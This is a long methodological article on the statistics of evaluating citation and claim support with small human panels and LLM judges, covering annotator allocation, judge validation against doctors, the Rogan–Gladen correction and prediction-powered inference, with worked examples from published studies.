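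Even a mediocre judge can do the flagging. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that model ratings can reduce the number of human reviews needed even when they predict human ratings only modestly well. According to the paper, a small pilot may overstate how well the model ratings predict human ones, in which case the team will plan too few reviews.

Weighting requires that every pair had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A sample of pairs on which several models disagreed does not meet this condition if nobody reviewed the pairs on which they agreed. An audit of clinical guidelines left most of its pairs unreviewed in a similar way. Jin, Fang and colleagues (*Med-V1*, 2026) trained a small model to judge whether biomedical articles support claims, and ran it on about 57,000 guideline statements and the articles they cite. The model labelled about 1,600 pairs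 as partial contradictions and 1,100 as strong ones. Two annotators reviewed 50 pairs from each group and confirmed 32 of the 100 as real misattributions.

The 32% rate of faulty citations applies only to the audited sample, not to all guideline citations or even all the flagged ones, since the two groups differ in size. The weighted estimate is about 700 to 1,000 misattributions among the 2,700 flagged pairs, depending on how the 32 divide between the groups. That is 1.2% to 1.8% of all 57,000 pairs, before allowing for the small sample. Nobody reviewed the other 95% of the pairs, so the number of contradictions the model missed is unknown. Jin and colleagues don't claim an overall rate. They present the audit as a way to find cases for experts to check, and a balanced sample is well suited to that.

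### More pairs or more annotators per pair

The example panel produced 900 labels, three for each of 300 pairs. The same effort could have covered 900 pairs once or 180 pairs five times. For the average vote share, which is 87.7% in the example table, the variance is

(B + W/K) / N

where N is the number of pairs, K the number of annotators per pair, B the variation between pairs and W the variation between annotators on the same pair. W is half the disagreement rate, or 0.047, and B is 0.061.

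| Pairs | Annotators per pair | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | ±2.1 points |
| 450 | 2 | ±2.7 points |
| 300 | 3 | ±3.1 points |
| 180 | 5 | ±3.9 points |
| 90 | 10 | ±5.3 points |

For estimating an overall rate, it is always better to label new pairs than to add annotators, because new pairs reduce every source of sampling error and extra annotators reduce only W. But a team with one label per pair can't measure agreement or see which pairs are disputed. A reasonable compromise for 900 labels is to have all three annotators label the same 100 pairs and to divide another 600 pairs among them.

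Recent research appears to favor collecting more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two models on datasets with several ratings per item to find the smallest number of labels that would reliably show which model was better. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and these smallest label sets almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few.

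Most of those datasets concern subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, and many raters help most when researchers want to capture the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty advise using more items instead when the aim is only to match the majority's verdict, as it usually is for a panel that checks support. The evidence for that advice is mixed. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The cheapest design for majority-vote accuracy had one rater per item on a set of toxic comments, 40 on a set of chatbot conversations and 100 on a set of statements rated for offensiveness.

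The required budget also varies widely. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), one hate-speech dataset needed 200 labels with one rater per item, while another needed 10,000 with 100 raters per item on the same measure. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where crowd workers judged explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. A team would do better to estimate B and W from its own pilot than to copy a ratio from any of these studies.

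The formula also treats each label as coming from a different person, but the same three people usually label every pair, and adding pairs doesn't average out one person's strictness. When simulations kept track of individual raters, the number of labels needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 on the toxic comments, where the same people rated whole batches of 20. On the chatbot conversations, 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who the raters were and 0.045 when it took them into account.

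Suppose the supported rate varies across potential annotators with a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing three of them at random adds a margin of about 3.4 points, slightly more than the margin from drawing 300 pairs. The combined margin is about ±4.6 points. The team needs more annotators to reduce their part of it, but they don't all have to label the same pairs.

### 100 pairs from a dataset of 1.5 million

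Jin and colleagues trained their model on MedFact-Synth, a dataset of 1,497,981 claims and article abstracts with labels from language models. The labels run from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). To check the labels, three annotators with biomedical training independently labelled 100 random instances, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus.

| Labels compared with the consensus | Same label on the five-point scale | Same side (contradicts, neutral, agrees) |
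|---|---|---|
| MedFact-Synth | 74 | 87 |
| Annotator 1 | 54 | 73 |
| Annotator 2 | 57 | 75 |
| Annotator 3 | 69 | 78 |

By the looser standard, an estimated 87% of the dataset's labels are right, with an interval from 79% to 92%, so the number of labels on the wrong side could be from about 116,000 to 314,000. For five-point labels, the estimate is 74%, with an interval from 65% to 82%. Jin and colleagues describe the sample as initial evidence rather than a full assessment. It is more than enough to show that most labels are reasonable, but much too small for finer questions, such as how accurate the contradiction labels are. About a quarter of the dataset's labels are contradictions, so a random sample of 100 contains roughly 25 of them, and a rate of 80% on 25 pairs has an interval from 61% to 91%.

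The dataset's labels matched the consensus more often than any of the three annotators did, even though the consensus came from those same annotators and should have favoured them. But the margin over the best annotator is only five instances. Even if those were the only instances on which just one of the two, the dataset or that annotator, matched the consensus, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The advantage over the other two annotators is much clearer on the five-point scale. The annotators' initial labels differed so much that three other people might have reached a different consensus on some instances, and the intervals don't account for that.

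The sample also came from filtered data. The pipeline started with about 20 million claim–article pairs and kept only those for which at least two of three models gave the same label and the third was within one point. The 87% therefore applies to pairs on which the models already agreed, which are probably easier than the rest. The figure would probably be lower if the same models labeled every pair.

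### Comparing two systems with 50 claims each

Comparing two systems takes more pairs than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) compared a system that retrieves passages from 24 research papers with one that browses a wiki a model had compiled from them. Both answered 13 questions about the papers. Cochran preregistered the main comparison, publishing the hypotheses and decision rules before any scoring. He added a human check of the citations later, and fixed its rules before anyone labelled a claim. Two annotators who didn't know there were two systems judged 50 cited claims from each system.

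| Labels | Retrieval | Wiki | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, annotator 1 | 78% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Supported, annotator 2 | 78% | 86% | 0.30 |
| Unsupported, annotator 1 | 16% | 6% | 0.11 |
| Unsupported, annotator 2 | 16% | 10% | 0.37 |

One annotator's labels show no difference in the supported rate, and the other's put the wiki 8 points ahead, which isn't statistically significant. The annotators agreed on 94 of the 100 claims, so disagreement on six made the difference between a tie and what looks like a clear lead.

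The results also don't establish that the systems are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 16 points in favour of retrieval to 16 in favour of the wiki for the first annotator, and from 7 in favour of retrieval to 23 in favour of the wiki for the second. Cochran would have needed about 360 claims from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 78% and 86%. The two systems had produced only 132 and 241 cited claims in total, so a sample that size would have required many more questions.

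Cochran points out that clustering weakens the comparison further. The 50 claims from each system came from only 13 answers. If claims from the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 provide about as much information as 27 independent claims. Miller recommends comparing systems item by item wherever possible, because this can increase precision when both systems process identical items. These systems wrote different claims, so Cochran could have paired them only by question, which leaves 13 comparisons.

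The finite-population correction made no difference for 300 pairs out of 500,000, but it matters here. Cochran's planned test used it because the 50 claims were a large part of the 132 and 241 available. The correction lowers the p-value for the first annotator's unsupported rates from 0.11 to 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Both values are calculated correctly, but the corrected one applies only to the 373 claims these systems happened to produce. The uncorrected one is more relevant to anyone choosing between the systems, because they will ask new questions. Similarly, the interval in the example table describes the 500,000 pairs in the collection, not the model's future outputs.

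The check of 100 claims was much more useful for exposing a programming error than for its intended purpose. An automatic scorer had originally rated 40% of the wiki's cited claims as supported and only 19% of the retrieval system's. The annotators disagreed with it on about half of the sample, and Cochran traced many of the disagreements to the error, which had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. With full passages, the scorer's figures became 42% for the wiki and 54% for retrieval, which reversed the ranking. The error had shortened the evidence for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims, including 49 of the 50 in the sample, so even a sample of ten claims would almost certainly have included several affected ones.

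## Using a small panel to check an automatic judge

In Cochran's study, 100 labelled claims were enough to show that an automatic judge read only the start of each passage. Most teams have the harder task of establishing whether a judge is accurate enough for its labels to replace human ones on hundreds of thousands of pairs that no person will read.

The argument has four steps, and each rests on an assumption.

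| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The panel labels a sample | The panel's labels are correct |
| The team compares the judge's labels with the panel's | The comparison captures both kinds of mistake, wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones |
| The judge labels the rest of the collection | It makes each kind of mistake as often there as in the sample |
| The team reports the share of claims that the judge accepted | The two kinds of mistake cancel out, or the team has corrected for them |

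For the second step, the team needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because an agreement rate doesn't show which way the judge's mistakes fall. A judge that matches the panel on 88% of pairs has exactly the right supported rate if its mistakes fall evenly in both directions, but its rate is 12 points too high if every mistake is accepting an unsupported claim.

### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, used GPT-4 as an automatic judge of medical citations. Their system, SourceCheckup, started with 1,200 web pages from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and judged each statement against every source in the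 same answer, for a total of more than 40,000 pairs. By GPT-4's judgments, between about 50% and 90% of each model's answers contained at least one statement that none of the sources supported.

Wu, Wu and colleagues published a larger version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. They tested seven models on 800 questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and again found that between 50% and 90% of answers weren't fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

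Three US-licensed doctors reviewed 284 pairs to validate the judge for the 2024 preprint. The judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, agreed with the doctors' majority label on 88.0% of them, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2%. The preprint concludes that the judge performs as well as experts. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article about the project, goes further and suggests that models could do such evaluations "without requiring expensive human expertise".

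The doctors saw the judge's verdict on each pair before forming their own view, because their task was to say whether that verdict was correct. Like the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels, they may have leaned towards it, which would have raised their agreement with the judge and with one another.

Wu and colleagues also report no significant difference between the doctors' majority labels and the judge's (p = 0.21). Their test compares only how often each chose "supported", so two annotators who each accepted half of the pairs would pass it even if they disagreed about every pair. A non-significant result doesn't show that the rates are equal either. With 284 pairs, a p-value of 0.21 corresponds to a gap of about four or five points in the supported rate, unless nearly all the pairs had the same label, and the data would also fit a gap of more than ten points. The uncertainty is larger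 still because the 284 pairs came from only 72 questions.

All of those pairs came from answers by GPT-4 without web search, although the judge also labeled answers from four other systems. A further check on 100 pairs from Claude 2.1 gave a reassuring 89% agreement (interval 81% to 94%). The doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the judge had rejected, and confirmed 105 of the rejections. This is good evidence that the judge rarely rejected that system's statements wrongly. But the doctors saw only rejected statements, so they couldn't catch any unsupported ones that the judge had accepted.

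### Matching a consensus and matching a colleague

The preprint's main comparison, 88.0% against 85.2%, favours the judge because a majority vote removes many of the mistakes individual doctors make, so the consensus is easier to match than a single doctor. If the doctors' mistakes were independent and equally common for both labels, their 85.2% agreement would mean that each was right about 92% of the time and their majority about 98%. A judge as accurate as one doctor would then match another doctor on 85.2% of pairs but the consensus on 90.4%.

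The judge's 88.0% agreement with the consensus corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, slightly below a doctor's. A judge with 87% accuracy would make about two thirds more mistakes than a doctor but still match the consensus as often as the doctors matched one another.

A fairer comparison leaves out one doctor at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted doctor agrees more with the other two. The preprint gives the agreement rate for each pair of raters, rounded to whole percentages, which is enough to make this comparison.

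| Doctor left out | Doctor's average agreement with the other two | Judge's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| Doctor 2 | 86.5% | 83.0% |
| Doctor 3 | 84.0% | 86.5% |

The judge does slightly worse than two of the doctors and slightly better than the third, and chance could account for all three gaps. The results are reasonably good evidence that the judge agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, apart from the problem that the doctors had seen its verdicts. They don't show that it agreed better. The same rates imply that the doctors split on 63 of the 284 pairs, and that about half of the judge's 34 mismatches with the consensus were among those pairs.

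The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, turns the leave-one-out comparison into a formal procedure. It removes each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or the removed annotator is closer to the remaining ones. A significance test then determines whether the judge has done well enough to replace that person, with an allowance in the judge's favour because a model is cheaper than a person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators, which means at least two on a panel of three.

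A judge that passes is an acceptable substitute for a panel member, but it may still be inaccurate. If the judge and the whole panel miss the same qualifications, the judge will pass easily. The team also has to choose the size of the allowance, and should do so before seeing the results.

The unfair comparison is still in use. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reports that VeriFact, a judge that checks statements against patients' records, agreed with clinicians' judgments 93.2% of the time. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, and the article says the judge outperformed them. If the clinicians' judgments were the majority votes of three people, a judge no more accurate than any one of them would agree with the majority 92.9% of the time.

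### FactEHR

Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, asked four models to break 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into short facts. GPT-4o then judged 987,266 pairs of texts, at a cost of about $10,000. In about half of the pairs, it decided whether a note supported one of the facts. In the other half, it decided whether the list of facts supported a sentence from the note, which reveals what the list left out.

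Seven clinical experts (two board-certified physicians, two residents, two medical students and a clinical researcher) labelled a random sample of 1,036 of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 on the pairs that two of them labelled. The paper gives the number of these pairs as 100 in one place and 200 in another, so the margin of error for kappa is roughly 0.16 or 0.11, respectively.

The judge had a precision of 0.86, meaning the experts agreed with 86% of its "supported" labels. Its recall (sensitivity) was 0.96. Both figures are in the main text, but the specificity, 64.7%, is only in an appendix. The published rates fit the following counts.

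| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: supported | 696 | 28 |
| Experts: unsupported | 110 | 202 |

The judge accepted 78% of the sample and the experts accepted 70%, so the judge's count overstated support by 8 percentage points. It accepted more than a third of the pairs the experts rejected. The judge looks better on precision and recall because most pairs were supported. Even a judge that accepted every pair would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.70.

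Munnangi and colleagues say that these results closely mirror the judge's performance on their development set of 2,468 pairs, and conclude that it is a reasonable proxy for human judgment. Recall was the same, and precision fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. But specificity was 64.7%, compared with about 76% implied by the development results and the 87% the researchers had assumed when they calculated how many pairs to label. With 312 unsupported pairs, the interval for specificity runs from 59% to 70%, so chance alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

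Some of GPT-4o's low measured specificity may come from expert mistakes, though, because most pairs had only one expert label. If those mistakes were independent and equally common for both labels, a kappa of 0.67 would mean that each expert was right about 92% of the time. Measured against such labels, even a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 82%. GPT-4o's true specificity would be estimated at about 79% instead of the measured 65%. Most of the difference would come from supported claims that experts wrongly labelled unsupported, because supported claims are so common that mislabelling even a small share of them fills a large part of the "unsupported" group.

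### Why precision doesn't carry over to a subset

The judge accepted between 97.0% and 98.5% of the facts that GPT-4o had written, depending on the type of note. Precision depends on how many claims are supported in the first place, so multiplying these rates by the judge's precision of 0.86 does not show that only about 85% of the facts were supported. In the table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at their measured values, and only the share of claims that are truly supported changes.

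| Claims that are truly supported | Judge's precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 70%, as in the labelled sample | 86% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 98% | 99% |

In a collection with few unsupported claims, the judge has few chances to accept one by mistake. The precision of 0.86 was measured on a sample that mixed four models' outputs and both kinds of pair. Most of the unsupported pairs were probably sentences that a list of facts had left out, since the judge accepted only 79% of sentences for GPT-4o's lists on procedure notes and 49% for lists from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model tested.

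Even the sensitivity and specificity measured on the sample don't carry over to the larger set of GPT-4o's facts. The judge accepted 96.1% of the supported claims in the sample, so at that rate it would have accepted only 96.1% of the larger set even if every claim in it were supported. It accepted 98.5%, so it must have accepted GPT-4o's facts more readily than the sample as a whole. Those facts may have been easier to verify, or GPT-4o may have favored its own writing.

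Finding out requires labeling pairs from the subset itself. Munnangi and colleagues did some of this in a separate review of 20 notes, where experts found all of GPT-4o's facts correct, compared with 45% of Llama 3's. On procedure and nursing notes, the judge had accepted 84% of Llama 3's facts. The 45% and 84% figures cover different notes, and the reviewers may have applied a different standard, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge accepted many of Llama 3's errors.

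### Correcting the judge's count

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity do hold for the collection, a team can use them to correct the judge's count. Suppose the team in the example table runs a judge on all 500,000 pairs, and the judge accepts 92.0% of them. The counts below, which are made up like the votes, compare the judge's verdicts with the majority votes on the 300 pairs with panel labels.

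| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: supported | 262 | 5 |
| Panel: unsupported | 12 | 21 |

The judge's sensitivity is 262 out of 267, or 98.1%, and its specificity is 21 out of 33, or 63.6%. It accepts most of the supported claims and some of the unsupported ones, so if θ is the true supported rate, the share p that it accepts is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

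Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.920 + 0.636 − 1) / (0.981 + 0.636 − 1), or 90.1%. The collection would contain about 50,000 unsupported claims, compared with the judge's count of 40,000.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction together with an interval that allows for uncertainty in p, the sensitivity and the specificity. With 500,000 judged pairs, p is almost exact, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels, and more than half of it from the 33 pairs that the panel rejected. The interval for a specificity of 21 out of 33 runs from 47% to 78%, and the corrected rate depends on where in that range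 the true specificity lies.

| Judge's specificity | Corrected supported rate | Unsupported claims in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 86.3% | About 68,000 |
| 63.6%, as measured | 90.1% | About 50,000 |
| 78% | 91.9% | About 40,000 |

With the uncertainty in sensitivity included, the interval for the corrected rate runs from 86.4% to 93.7%. The interval from the panel's labels alone was slightly narrower, at 85.0% to 92.1%. The half a million extra labels therefore did not make the team's estimate more precise, at least for the overall rate.

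The correction beats the panel's own labels only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% if half of the claims are supported. If 89% are supported, as in the example, both must be above about 92%. When they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark that compares answers. Predicting which answer people prefer is a different task from judging support, so neither result establishes whether these judges are accurate enough for entailment.

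### Finding more unsupported pairs

The correction's precision depends on the mix of supported and unsupported pairs among the labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing a fixed number of labels gives a best mix for the example judge of about 83 unsupported pairs and 217 supported ones, which would reduce the margin from about 3.5 points to 3.1. But the team doesn't know which pairs are unsupported until the panel has labelled them.

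Having the panel label 150 pairs that the judge accepted and 150 that it rejected biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge rejects only 8% of the collection, so a sample with half rejected pairs contains far too many of its false alarms and too few of the unsupported claims that it missed. The example judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 64%, but this sample would put them at 82% and 95%. Correcting the supported rate with those estimates would give an impossible 113%.

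The team can avoid this by weighting each pair by the number of pairs it represents in the collection. It can also skip sensitivity and specificity and treat the accepted and rejected pairs as two strata, like the flagged and unflagged pairs discussed earlier.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction makes no use of the fact that the panel accepted 267 of 300 randomly chosen pairs. It takes only the judge's error rates from the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the panel's own supported rate. In its basic form, the estimate is

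judge's rate in the collection + (panel's rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

In the example, the judge accepted 274 of the 300 sampled pairs (91.3%) and the panel accepted 89.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was therefore 2.3 points too high, and subtracting this from 92.0% gives 89.7%.

The method is more precise than using the panel alone because the difference between the two sets of labels varies less than the panel's labels do. The panel and the judge gave different labels to only 17 of the 300 pairs, so the average difference depends less on which pairs were sampled than the panel's rate does. A refined version, PPI++, subtracts the judge's rate in the sample from its rate in the collection, multiplies the result by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and adds this to the panel's rate. A factor of 1 gives the basic formula. If the judge is useless,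 the factor is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the panel's rate.

| Method | Supported rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's count, uncorrected | 92.0% | ±0.1 points |
| Panel alone | 89.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 90.1% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 89.7% | ±2.7 points |
| PPI++ | 89.5% | ±2.6 points |

The margin in the first row is tiny because it ignores the judge's mistakes, so reporting only that row would be badly misleading. With prediction-powered inference, the 300 human labels give about as much information as 520 would on their own, or 570 with PPI++. Needing fewer labels is useful when the annotators are doctors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method's variance is always smaller than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples, and finds the same advantage in simulations with limited data.

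Prediction-powered inference also doesn't require the judge to have the same error rate throughout the collection. It needs only the average difference between panel and judge, which a random sample estimates correctly even if the judge is strict with clinical notes and lenient with news. But it depends on the sample having the same mix of claims as the collection. If the team had labelled 150 supported and 150 unsupported pairs and applied the formula without weights, the estimate would be about 75%, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be about 90%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, since researchers often reuse a labelled set they collected earlier for another purpose.

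Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for auditing a single collection, where the team can draw its own random sample. Both methods estimate the rate the panel would have reported if it had labelled everything, and neither corrects the panel's own mistakes.

### When the judge's error rates change

A judge's error rates can differ between datasets, but teams that reuse a judge on new data usually rely on its old rates. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on 14 sets of human-labelled claims and found that sensitivity and specificity varied widely between sets. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 53%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse, so averaging the two rates made the judges look equally good. These were among the strongest judges of 2024, and newer models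 may well vary less, but a team can't assume that without checking.

The judges also tended to miss unsupported claims that reused much of the source's wording, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A new model could therefore look less reliable than the old one just because it paraphrases more.

Godbole and Jia then tried a correction like Rogan and Gladen's, measuring Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates on one system's output and using them to correct its estimates for five others. Averaged over different choices of the first system, the correction improved the estimates on one of four datasets and made them worse on the other three. It did worst when the first system was GPT-3.5 Turbo. On news summaries, the average error for the other systems rose from 4.5 points to 65.6, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made the fewest unsupported claims of any system, too few to estimate the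 judge's specificity.

Adjusting the judge's cutoff score worked better. If a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, the team can move the cutoff until the judge accepts as many claims in the labelled sample as people did. This reduced the average error on all four datasets, to between 1.9 and 6.0 points.

Comparisons between systems are especially easy to get wrong, because the judge's error rates can differ from one system to another. Suppose 80% of the claims from each of two systems, A and B, are supported, and the judge's sensitivity is 95% for both. Its specificity is 80% for A but only 50% for B, perhaps because B's errors are subtler. The judge then accepts 80% of A's claims and 86% of B's. If the team corrects both figures using the error rates measured on A, it gets 80% and 88%, so the correction widens the apparent gap from 6 to 8 points when the two systems are equally accurate.

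Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. He compared two models' answers to exam questions, Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. He summarises a judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models' answers in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so at 0.18 it magnifies every error in the judge's count more than fivefold. In biology, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

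Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system, with an interval, and treating all the results with caution when J is low. A team that compares five systems therefore needs labelled pairs from each of them. SourceCheckup's 284 pairs came from one of the five systems it evaluated, so they can't show whether the judge was equally accurate on the others. The later checks on Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 with web search provide a little evidence about this.

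A judge's errors also grow when a team scores whole answers instead of single statements. SourceCheckup passes an answer only if the judge finds support for every statement, and GPT-4 with web search produced about six statements per answer. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of supported statements at random, it would fail about a quarter of fully supported six-statement answers. Errors also grow when the judge misses unsupported claims. On one set of interview summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points, and the share of summaries containing one by up to 29.8 points. A team that reports a rate for whole answers should check the judge against human labels for whole answers.

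### Giving the judge some of the labels

The panel's labels can also improve the judge. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested judges on FaithBench's deliberately difficult summaries. Without examples, OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 68.8%. The researchers then showed it nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that annotators had marked, and its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. In Fiedler's terms, J rose from 0.38 to 0.68.

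Such a large gain is likely only when people have already annotated other outputs based on the same source. That suits a benchmark that tests every new model on a fixed set of articles, but most sources in a collection of 500,000 pairs will have no human labels. General examples of how the panel applies its rules, such as whether a likely inference counts, might still help. A team that tries this should first divide its labelled pairs between the prompt and the check, because a pair whose answer is in the prompt can no longer be used to test the judge. If 50 of the 300 pairs in the example go into the prompt, 250 remain for the check, and only about 27 of those will be unsupported.
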